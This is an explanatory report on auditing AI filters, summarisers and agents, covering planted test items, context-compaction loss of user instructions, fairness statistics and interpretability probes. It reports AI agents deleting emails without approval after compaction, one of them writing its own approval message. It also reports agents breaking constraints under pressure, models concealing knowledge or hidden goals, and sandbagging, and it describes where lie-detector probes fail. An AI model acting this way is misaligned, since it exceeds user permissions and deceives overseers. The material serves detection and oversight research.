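6. Remove the planted items from case files, statistics and training data.

Using the normal intake matters because an item can disappear before the filter makes any decision, as when software misreads a CV. The last step protects filters that learn from analysts' decisions. If an analyst dismisses a planted alert because it is a test, the software can learn to close real alerts of the same kind.

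Planted items can also do harm. A fictional applicant who ranks 15th pushes a real one out of the top twenty, so an employer should run this test on a copy of the system. A planted alert could lead an analyst to disconnect a working machine, so someone on duty has to know that the alert is a test.

The overall pass rate depends on the mix of items the operator plants. Suppose the security company plants 30 alerts of each of three kinds, and its software passes on 29 about stolen passwords, 28 about malicious software and 12 about staff copying customer files. The overall pass rate is 77%. If 90% of real attacks involve stolen passwords and the rest divide evenly between the other two kinds, recall is about 94%. If half involve staff copying files and the rest divide evenly, it is about 68%. The separate rates are more useful than the average, and the low rate for file copying is worth fixing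 whatever the real mix is. The test cannot reveal a weakness against a kind of attack that nobody thought to plant.

### Fictional threats in airport X-ray screening

Airports have planted test items on a large scale for more than two decades. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator would soon add a system called threat image projection to its new baggage scanners. The system inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer (the screener) notices it.

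Many airports use a screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats the screener detects, to decide who needs more training. Under European Union rules, screeners below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cited earlier figures of about 80% and 90%.

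Fifty-one screeners also rated 600 of the airport's planted images for realism. They found visible faults in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scene was implausible, for example a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems. The problems were far more common when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

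Unrealistic images could inflate the hit rate if screeners learn to spot the fault instead of the weapon. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger measured this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) by having 83 screeners search the same images in a simulated task. Threats that lined up badly with the other contents of the bag were easier to detect, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The error is small for a system with so many visible faults, but the estimate leaves out the implausible scenes.

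Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling results over time, because a few planted images provide little evidence about one screener's performance. They also recommend a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to find. A large library is also useful to an operator testing software, because a vendor that obtains a small one can tune its product to pass.

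Airports also plant threats to improve detection, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The hit rate therefore describes screeners who get regular tests and feedback. Software that doesn't learn from the test performs the same with or without planted items, but the analysts who read its output are more like screeners. Their attention may also vary over a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to detect fewer planted threats after ten minutes. Planting items directly in the analysts' queue would measure their misses separately from the software's.

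Operators can check whether their planted items look real. They could mix 50 of them with 50 confirmed real ones and ask an experienced analyst, or a second model, to tell them apart. Guessing would produce 60 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the planted items are recognizable, perhaps by a detail unrelated to the threat, such as consecutive reference numbers. A language model may behave differently if it identifies an item as a likely test, and the signs of this may be visible only in its internal activity.

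### Instructions planted in long conversations

Planting information can also test software that summarises. An AI agent on a long task eventually fills its context window, the amount of text its model can take in at once. Many systems then use compaction, which replaces the agent's working history with a much shorter summary so it can continue. The program that writes the summary, called a compactor, is a filter whose output goes to other software.

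In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted standing instructions from a user, such as a ban on sending emails without approval, and checked whether they survived when long histories were summarised. They wrote 15 instructions and prepared 150 histories: 50 chats, 50 tasks with software tools, and 50 online research sessions. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). They added each instruction in turn to the user's first message in every history. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the summary still contained the instruction, and its judgements were consistent with those of a second model and a human annotator.

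On average, the compactors kept 17% of the instructions. Two simple methods, one that keeps only the five latest turns and one that deletes less informative words, kept almost none. GPT-5.4 mini, tested on longer histories, did best, but the share it kept ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of history and the prompt.

Because they controlled what they planted, the researchers could change one thing at a time. Position made a large difference. These are the results for one compactor, the open model gpt-oss-120b, on histories with software tools:

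| Where the instruction appeared | Kept, history of 50,000 tokens | Kept, history of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Latest message | 81% | 80% |

The request to summarise comes at the end of the history, so the results suggest that an instruction survives better when it is close to that request. Labelling the instruction as important raised the same compactor's retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison. Repeating the instruction up to about ten times also helped, but the benefit had levelled off by about thirty repetitions.

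Wang and colleagues also tested whether the planted instructions were a fair substitute for real ones. They found 126 real constraints in reports of software problems that coding agents had worked on, and ran the compactors on the agents' histories. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. Most kept a larger share of the real constraints than of the planted ones, partly because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked. The planted test therefore overstated the loss for those compactors, but both tests showed that most constraints were lost.

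### Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect

A planting test shows whether an item gets through, but not which feature of the item made the difference. An auditor can test a feature by changing it and keeping everything else the same. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with different ethnicities and genders on otherwise identical CVs, then ranked each version against a job description. If CVs with one group's names consistently rank higher, the applicants' qualifications can't explain the difference.

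Rezk and colleagues altered a comedian's biography by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and excerpt. A search for the painkiller Tylenol then ranked it in the top five instead of 17th, which must have pushed another result out of the top five. The 21 people in their workshops saw only the altered ranking and at first accepted it. They questioned the biography after the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely. Someone comparing the two rankings would have noticed the change immediately.

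A language model's results can vary from run to run, so an auditor should also submit some identical pairs to measure this variation. If the shortlisting decision differs in 5% of identical pairs of CVs, a difference in 6% of pairs with altered names does not show bias.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose an employer submits 200 pairs of CVs, and the software treats both versions the same in 185 of them. In 12 of the other 15 pairs, it shortlists only the first group's version, and in 3 it shortlists only the second's. If names made no difference, each of the 15 pairs would be equally likely to favour either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time.

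Auditors outside a company often have to create fictional users, known as sock puppets, to run such tests. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, note that these accounts imitate real behaviour imperfectly, especially after the first few interactions. Platforms may also block them or require a separate phone number for each. Recruiting real users avoids the imitation problem, but real users differ in many ways, so the auditor can't tell which difference affected the output. An operator can submit any pairs it likes to its own filter.

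### Deciding when two feeds are similar

Two news feeds are harder to compare than the results for a pair of CVs, because the feeds can contain entirely different articles and still give the reader much the same information. Cen and Shah, in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2021), designed a general audit for rules that require a platform to treat two inputs similarly, such as a rule that left-leaning and right-leaning users should see similar medical advice about COVID-19.

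Their definition of similarity rests on decisions, because people care about filtering mainly for its effect on what users go on to do. A filter is "decision-robust" for two inputs if nobody could tell with high confidence that the inputs differed by looking at the decisions that a user would make after seeing each feed. This has to hold for any user and any set of decisions. The auditor never observes real decisions, and works from the feeds alone:

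1. Run the filter on both inputs and collect a feed of m items from each.
2. Choose a statistical model of how the filter picks items, and estimate its r parameters from each feed. Call the two sets of estimates θ and θ′.
3. Calculate the distance between them, (θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′).
4. Fail the filter if the distance is at least (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε).

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a feed reveals the parameters. The auditor chooses ε, the acceptable rate of false alarms, and χ²ᵣ(1 − ε) is the corresponding cutoff from a standard chi-squared table.

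In the simplest case, the only parameter is the share of articles that come from public health bodies. If that share is 30% in one feed and 20% in the other, the Fisher information is 1 / (0.3 × 0.7), and the distance is 0.1² / 0.21, or about 0.048. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cutoff is 7.68 / m, where m is the number of articles in each feed. The filter passes with feeds of 100 articles, where the cutoff is 0.077, but fails with feeds of 200, where the same distance exceeds the cutoff of 0.038. A pass therefore means only that the test did not detect a difference at that feed length.

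Cen and Shah prove that, as the feeds grow longer, a filter that treats both inputs alike will fail the test at most a fraction ε of the time. For models with one parameter, they also prove that the test becomes as good at catching real differences as any unbiased test can be. There is no such proof for models with several parameters. The guarantee applies to each pair of inputs separately and assumes that the filter draws each item independently from the model. Real feeds often avoid showing similar posts together, which breaks that assumption.

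The auditor does not need users' data because the estimates represent a hypothetical "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed more closely than anyone else's. Under the paper's conditions, if the two feeds would not lead this user to different decisions, they would not lead other users to different decisions either.

A platform can make the test easier to pass by showing more varied content, which lowers the Fisher information. Cen and Shah welcome this as an incentive for diversity. But a platform can also pass this way without closing the gap between the two feeds' averages.

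### The feed that a user chose

Comparing two filtered feeds can't reveal an omission that affects both. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) instead compare each filtered feed with a baseline of content that the user agreed to see. On a platform where people follow accounts, the baseline could be all the posts from those accounts in chronological order, or a random selection of them.

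The audit uses almost the same calculation, but the auditor shuffles the two feeds so that neither is marked as the baseline, and calculates the distance in both directions. The platform fails if either distance reaches the cutoff for any tested user, real or fictional. The platform must provide a way to generate both feeds, but it can keep its algorithm secret.

Cen and colleagues chose this baseline because lawmakers struggle to define acceptable content, and in the United States rules that try to do so often conflict with free speech protections. The baseline leaves the choice to users, even if they choose badly. If someone follows accounts that spread conspiracy theories, a filter that removes all such theories could fail the audit.

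The same idea suits an email assistant that writes a daily digest, with the unfiltered inbox as the baseline. However, both audits compare the overall mix of two feeds. A digest with the right proportions of work, family and news can pass while leaving out the one message about a hospital appointment, so an operator still needs planted or sampled items to find individual omissions.

### Comparing omission rates between groups

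An operator can also look for systematic omissions in real outputs. Suppose reviewers check 200 meeting summaries from each of two offices. They find an omission in 24 of the first office's summaries (12%) and 44 of the second's (22%), a gap of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) ≈ 0.037

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 points. The second office probably has more omissions, but the gap could be trivial or very large. Samples of this size can also miss a real difference. If the true rates were 12% and 22%, about a quarter of such audits would give an interval that includes zero.

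The gap does not show that the summariser treats the offices differently. The second office might hold longer meetings, which give the summariser more facts to lose, or it might have a worse microphone. Comparing omissions per fact, or only meetings of similar length, accounts for the difference in length. Operators can control for more with altered pairs, for example by having the same people read one script aloud in both rooms.

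Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the comparison between offices. If reviewers catch only 70% of omissions in both offices, the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. If they catch a larger share in one office than in the other, they can produce a measured gap where no real one exists.

### How many comparisons an auditor can make

An auditor who compares enough groups will eventually find a gap by chance. The usual test flags a difference if its p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large when the groups are really the same, is below 0.05. Each comparison therefore has about a 5% chance of a false finding, and for k independent comparisons the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^k:

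| Comparisons | Chance of at least one false finding | Corrected p-value threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.0036 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 |

Fourteen comparisons are more likely than not to produce at least one false finding. Auditors reach that number quickly. Five offices make ten pairs, and checking three types of omission for each pair takes thirty comparisons.

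The last column shows the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%. The gap between the two offices has a p-value of about 0.008. It would count as a finding if the auditor had made six or fewer comparisons, but not if it was the largest gap in twenty. With 400 summaries from each office, the same gap would count even with twenty comparisons.

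The correction makes real differences harder to detect, so an auditor should choose a few comparisons in advance. The auditor can test anything else that looks interesting as the main question in a new sample.

The 2023 audit by Cen and colleagues only partly corrects for repeated testing. When it tests n users, it caps the false-alarm rate for each user at 1/n. With 20 independent tests at that cap, a fully compliant platform still has about a 64% chance of failing at least one. An auditor can keep the overall false-alarm rate to 5% by setting the rate for each user at 0.05/n.

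### Testing whether a summariser drops minority views

A summariser that looks for the main points of a discussion might leave out views that only a few people expressed. Participants in workshops run by Rezk and colleagues raised a similar concern about search results, including the absence of minority or alternative perspectives. Their comments show that users worry about this, but not how often it happens, and a ranking can place a view too low for users to notice even when no summariser is involved.

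An operator can test why a summariser leaves out a view by comparing its summaries of altered pairs. Suppose eight people in a consultation support a new bus route and two oppose it. The operator makes a second version in which eight oppose it and two support it, with the same arguments in similar words, and summarises both versions several times. If the summaries leave out whichever view has two supporters, the summariser is dropping minority views. If they leave out opposition in both versions, it is favouring one side.

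The written standard must specify what a fair summary would contain. If each view gets space in proportion to its support, the two dissenters might get one sentence, but a summary for a safety review might have to include every objection, however few people raised it.

### Putting a dropped item back

To find out whether an omission made a difference, the auditor restores the dropped item, runs the later step again and checks whether the result changes. This applies the standard that defines an item's importance by its effect on a later decision.

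The later step needs several runs with the item and several without, because its result may vary even when the input is the same. If an agent makes a mistake in 3 of 10 runs without the item and in none of 10 with it, chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.21). A third set of runs with an irrelevant item of similar length helps to check whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

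Restoring dropped items in groups is faster than testing them one at a time. Suppose restoring all 64 dropped documents changes the result. The auditor restores half of them, then half of whichever group still changes the result, and reaches a single document after six rounds. This works if one document is responsible, but it can fail if two documents change the result only when restored together.

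### Deleted emails after compaction

Wang and colleagues used restoration to test what happens when an agent loses an instruction. Their experiment imitates an incident reported in February 2026, in which an agent began deleting a Meta researcher's emails after compaction. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool, and nothing prevented it from deleting emails without approval.

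When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model compacted it using a prompt from an existing agent program. The researchers then told the agent to continue, in words that did not authorise any deletion. They did this from 20 saved points with five different phrases, which made 100 sessions for each condition:

| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
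| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary had kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped it (37%). Losing the instruction therefore seems to account for much of the problem. Restating it prevented more than half of the violations. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own approval message and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

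The effective sample is smaller than the number of sessions, because each group of five sessions shared the same history and summary. The zero rate before compaction comes from only 20 separate histories, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The experiment also used only one model.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in simulated workplaces. Each agent had a legitimate task that it could finish within its permissions. In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether the agent's history still contained its constraints and whether the software offered it a forbidden action. Each cell in this table covers 300 runs:

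| Share of runs with a violation | No forbidden action on offer | Forbidden action on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints kept | 0% | 9% |
| Constraints dropped | 0% | 55% |

Adding urgency to the task had a much smaller effect, raising the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

The researchers then ran ten new tasks, such as refunding a customer or undoing a software release. Every task put the agents under pressure and made a forbidden action available. With the constraints dropped, the agents violated them in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% to 92% by model. The researchers repeated the runs with only the constraints restored and found no violations.

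A final comparison tested whether compaction itself or the loss of constraints caused the violations. Agents violated constraints in 87% of runs when the compacted history omitted them, and in 0% when it kept them or when agents had the full history. Each figure covers 100 runs. This comparison used the four tasks with the highest violation rates in the previous experiment, so the earlier 62% is a better guide to the wider set of tasks. A true violation rate of about 1% could still produce zero violations in 250 runs. In the first experiment, agents on other tasks sometimes ignored constraints they could still see, with a violation rate of 9%.

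Ying and colleagues deliberately left the constraints out of their summaries, so their results show what happens after a loss but not how often compaction causes one. The planted instructions provide evidence of how often compaction causes losses, since ordinary compactors lost most of them.

The two studies reached different conclusions about how well restoration works. One possible reason is that Ying and colleagues kept the constraints available throughout the task, whereas Wang and colleagues added one sentence to the next message and left the faulty summary in place. In at least one session, that summary had also changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails. An auditor who restores an item should therefore add the missing sentence and correct the whole summary. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation would need to be tested separately.

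An operator's easiest protection may be to remove the agent's ability to take the forbidden action. An email program that blocks all deletions until the user presses a button works even if the agent loses track of an instruction.

### Checking each hand-over of an agent's state

Restoration can show that a missing instruction mattered, but the auditor first has to know that it went missing. In a long task, information can disappear at many points. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a record at each hand-over, meaning each time the software around the model moves information between the agent's working context, its session history, its long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight kinds of hand-over, including these four:

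| Hand-over | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The summary omits a user's instruction or a reference number | Instructions and reference numbers before and after, and a pointer to the full history |
| Merging memories | A claim survives without its source's limits on how to use it | The original entries, their sources and any entries that the merger replaced |
| Passing work to another agent | An earlier error spreads to the second agent | The task, the information and permissions passed on, and the result |
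| Undoing a step | The files return to their earlier state but the model's stored context doesn't | Matching identifiers for the saved files, history, memory and model state |

Software can use fixed rules to check whether a summary keeps some kinds of information, for instance by searching it for every reference number that appeared in the history. Checking for instructions needs a model, because a summary may paraphrase them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest listing the user's instructions before the agent reads any untrusted material, then having a model look for each one in the summary. If one is missing, a fixed rule would block or repair the summary.

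They tested a prototype on 240 runs, half of which contained faults that they had inserted:

| What the software recorded | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Hand-overs, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Hand-overs, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

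The fixed checks missed only instructions that had disappeared from paraphrased text. They took well under a millisecond at each hand-over, and a record averaged about 500 bytes. Model checks are slower because each one requires another call to a model.

These detection rates are weak evidence of how well the records would catch faults in live use, because Shah and Kathrotia designed the records to catch six types of failure and then inserted 20 examples of each. The test contained no fault that they had not anticipated. The comparison does show why a log of tool calls is a poor place to look for omissions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, such a log would record the email deletions but not the summary that had lost the instruction. A correct check at compaction would have caught the missing instruction in 15 of the 20 summaries, before the agent deleted anything.

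The check is only as good as its list of instructions. Wang and colleagues built this list with a small model that reads only the user's messages, then added the list to the compacted history. It contained 90–95% of the planted instructions. In multiple-choice tests of what the agent would do next, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The method kept 88% of instructions that limit the agent's actions, such as a ban on sending emails, which was its lowest rate for any type of instruction. An operator can measure how many instructions its own list contains by planting some in the kinds of conversation its users have.

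## Reading a model's internal activity for information it left out

Adding an allergy to test consultations can show that an AI scribe omits allergies, but not why. The model's internal activity may have held no usable information about the allergy when it wrote the note. The model may have represented the allergy as minor, or represented it as important and still left it out. All three can produce the same note, and the model's own explanation is unreliable, so researchers have started to examine models' internal activity.

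### Three causes and their remedies

| What happened to the allergy | What an internal reading would have to show | What the operator should change |
|---|---|---|
| The model never registered it | No trace of the allergy when the model writes the note | The input, for instance by splitting a long transcript into shorter sections |
| The model registered it and treated it as minor | A trace of the allergy, but no sign that the model treated it as important | The instructions, by stating that every note must list allergies |
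| The model registered it as important and left it out | A trace of the allergy and a sign of its importance | Possibly the model itself, once the operator has ruled out a conflicting instruction |

The third case doesn't necessarily involve deceit, since a length limit or a privacy rule in the prompt may have forced the model to omit the allergy. It is still the most worrying of the three, because neither a shorter transcript nor clearer instructions will reliably stop a model from withholding information.

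The first case is the hardest to establish. Finding the allergy in the model's internal activity rules out this case, but finding nothing doesn't confirm it, because the method may be unable to detect the information in the form the model holds it.

Comparing the summary with its source doesn't show why a sentence is missing. *OmitEHR* (2026), for example, a method for finding gaps in AI-written hospital summaries, only estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record and checks whether the summary covers it.

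An agent's other text can help operators work out why it left something out. Agents often leave working notes, and if these mention that two of ten files failed to import, the agent had registered the failures even if its final report omits them. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents, uses this kind of evidence. Its model judge first lists the important facts that the agent demonstrably knew, and by which turn, then decides whether leaving one out was deceptive.

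An operator can also ask for the same summary at several lengths. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) did this and tracked which questions each summary could still answer. The models were fairly consistent about which information they dropped first and which they kept in even the shortest summaries. If a scribe includes the allergy in a 300-word note but not in a 100-word one, the model can evidently detect it but probably gives it low priority.

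### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which usually has thousands of entries. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from these numbers. A linear probe uses a weighted sum. To build one that detects whether a model has registered a drug allergy, an auditor would:

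1. Collect labelled examples, such as 500 transcripts that mention an allergy and 500 similar ones that don't.
2. Run the model on each transcript and save the activations from one layer at a fixed point, such as the last token before the note begins.
3. Fit a weight for each number, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum z tends to be high for transcripts with an allergy and low for the others.
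4. Turn the sum into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
5. Test the probe on transcripts that played no part in the fitting.

Suppose the model had only three activations, and the fitting gave weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4 and a constant of −1.0:

| | Transcript A | Transcript B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 2.0, −1.0, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −1.0 |
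| Probability that the model registered an allergy | 80% | 27% |

If the model's note for transcript A doesn't mention an allergy, the probe's result suggests that the model's internal activity represented one and the note left it out. But a probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so if the transcripts with allergies were also longer, the probe might be detecting length instead.

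To separate the second case from the third, the auditor would need another probe, this one for importance, and its training labels are harder to get. The test with shorter and shorter summaries could be one source of labels, because it shows the facts a model keeps longest.

Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, also called AUC. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

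### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Other methods produce words, so an auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. A model's last step converts activations into a probability for each possible next token. The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, applies that step to an earlier layer to show which words would get the highest probabilities there. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a newer method that reads out the concepts represented at intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

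*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating whole text descriptions of a model's activations. The method trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into a description and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which pushes the description to carry the same information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

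An auditor could use such descriptions at the point in a note where allergies belong. A mention of clindamycin there would be a useful lead, but its absence would mean little, because a short description can't list everything represented in the model's internal activity. Training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent one can be wrong. An auditor should check any findings with other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their case studies.

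### What studies of omission have found

In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for omitted facts layer by layer. They had small open models summarise English news articles in other languages and used software to pick out details such as numbers and dates. They counted a detail as omitted if it was in the reference summary but not in the model's, and as invented if it was in the model's summary but in neither the article nor the reference. They then used the logit lens to see how probable each detail was at every layer.

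In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, the probability of invented details began to increase around layer 20 and rose sharply at layer 23. The probability of omitted details stayed close to zero at almost every layer. The pattern was similar in the other two models.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since the model wrote the invented details and not the omitted ones. The more informative result is that omitted details rarely became probable in the middle layers and then faded, as they might if the models had been about to write them but suppressed them. However, the logit lens mainly shows what a model is likely to write. A model could represent a fact in another form, so the result can't distinguish facts the models never represented from facts they treated as minor.

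*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) shows that a model's internal activity can encode where information is even when its answer doesn't use it. The researchers placed a piece of information in a long prompt and trained probes at every layer to identify its position. When the prompt was a list of keys and values, a probe on at least one layer could locate the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly or replied that the information wasn't there. The task was to retrieve one particular item, though, whereas a summariser has to choose what to include from a whole document.

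Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary contains a given fact by changing that fact in the source. In one meeting transcript, a speaker says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The method changes this to "two thirds" and measures how much less probable a language model then finds the same summary:

change = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the altered source

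A summary that repeats "nearly three quarters" should become less probable, while the probability of one that says "a large share" should change less. The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one including a fact and one omitting it. With up to three alterations per fact, AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across four open models. The best method that compared only the texts scored 0.640.

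Much of the signal came from wording. After the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the source without changing its meaning, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the result. Someone also has to name the fact in advance, and the models that scored the summaries hadn't written them. The method can therefore help establish that a fact is missing, but not why.

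In a smaller experiment on one of these models, Falcon-7B, Karkehabadi and colleagues altered the source but restored the model's original activations at the position of the fact. Restoring them raised the probability of the complete summary more than that of the incomplete one. The effect was strongest in the first layer and faded towards zero in the last layers. This is some evidence that auditors should look for a source fact in the early layers, although it comes from only 57 pairs and one model.

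### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

In *Seamless Deception* (March 2026), Ashok, Armstrong and May trained classifiers to detect when a model is hiding what it knows, using only its output text and not its activations. They used further training or prompts to make models with 7 to 12 billion parameters conceal their knowledge of a topic, such as athletes or wars. The models then wrote short stories on unrelated subjects, and the classifier judged whether each story came from a concealing model.

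| How the model came to conceal the topic | Classifier accuracy | Accuracy of ten graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 98% | 70% |
| Prompt | 63% | 64% |

The classifiers' advantage over people came from the models with further training, whose writing had become more repetitive and less fluent. Prompts left subtler traces, which faded as models grew. For prompted models of 70 billion parameters or more, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifiers did no better than chance, even when trained on text from the same model. They gave every story the same label, and using a larger classifier didn't help.

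These failures are a reason to try reading activations instead. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives a model a question with several possible answers and records the activations at the last token of each answer. The method first uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and calculates the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. For a new question, it scores each answer by how far its activations point in the direction of that difference, and takes the highest-scoring answer as the one the model recognises.

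When a prompt told models to hide what they knew, the method identified the hidden answer 70% to 87% of the time across eight models. On questions the models couldn't answer, it picked the right option 28% to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy also fell to about that level on subjects where researchers had used unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge.

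The method therefore comes close to distinguishing information the model never registered from information it registered but left out. On a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hide its abilities unless given a password, the method separated hidden from missing knowledge with an AUC of 0.892. Behavioural evidence alone gave 0.845, and combining the two gave 0.929, so an auditor with access to both should use both.

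An auditor could adapt the method to a clinical note by listing four drugs after the transcript and reading from the model's internal activity which one it identifies as the patient's allergy. But the list would direct the model to the subject of allergies, so a correct reading would show that the model could identify the allergy when prompted, not that it had represented the allergy internally while writing the note. Dingeto also tested knowledge from training rather than facts in a document.

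Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied lies and honest answers with identical wording. In their hardest test, a model writes that it doesn't know the answer to a question, which is a lie only if the model does know. They built a detector by comparing the model's activations on 60 questions it could answer with those on 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The detector separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

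Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on their wider set of lies, using thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers. None of the detectors caught half of the lies on any model, so an operator using one at that setting would miss most of them.

### Why one lie detector isn't enough

A probe trained on one form of deception may not detect another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues measured how much this matters. For their training data, they paired each factual statement with two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, averaged them over most of the response, and trained a linear probe to identify which prompt the model had received.

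They then tested the probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses:

| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained with a standard pair of prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each set | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained about 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the facts used in training. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly found that the biggest difference between eight earlier probes was their training data.

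The dataset most like omission covered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The standard probe scored 0.518 on it, barely above chance. Probes trained with prompts about concealment did better, but none scored above 0.657. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. An operator who wants a probe for omissions should therefore train it on omissions from its own system rather than reuse a general lie detector.

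Another difficult test uses models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* (2026) that probes did poorly on such models. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results on the same models in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds, and some of the probes read many tokens and several layers at once. To test a response, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

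The test covered eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe had to separate a model's denial of its own hidden goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five versions, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for one trained to do badly at maths on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model might not have believed it had the goal. Its AUC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation may be right, but an auditor who didn't already know about the goal couldn't tell whether the model's denial was honest or the probe had failed.

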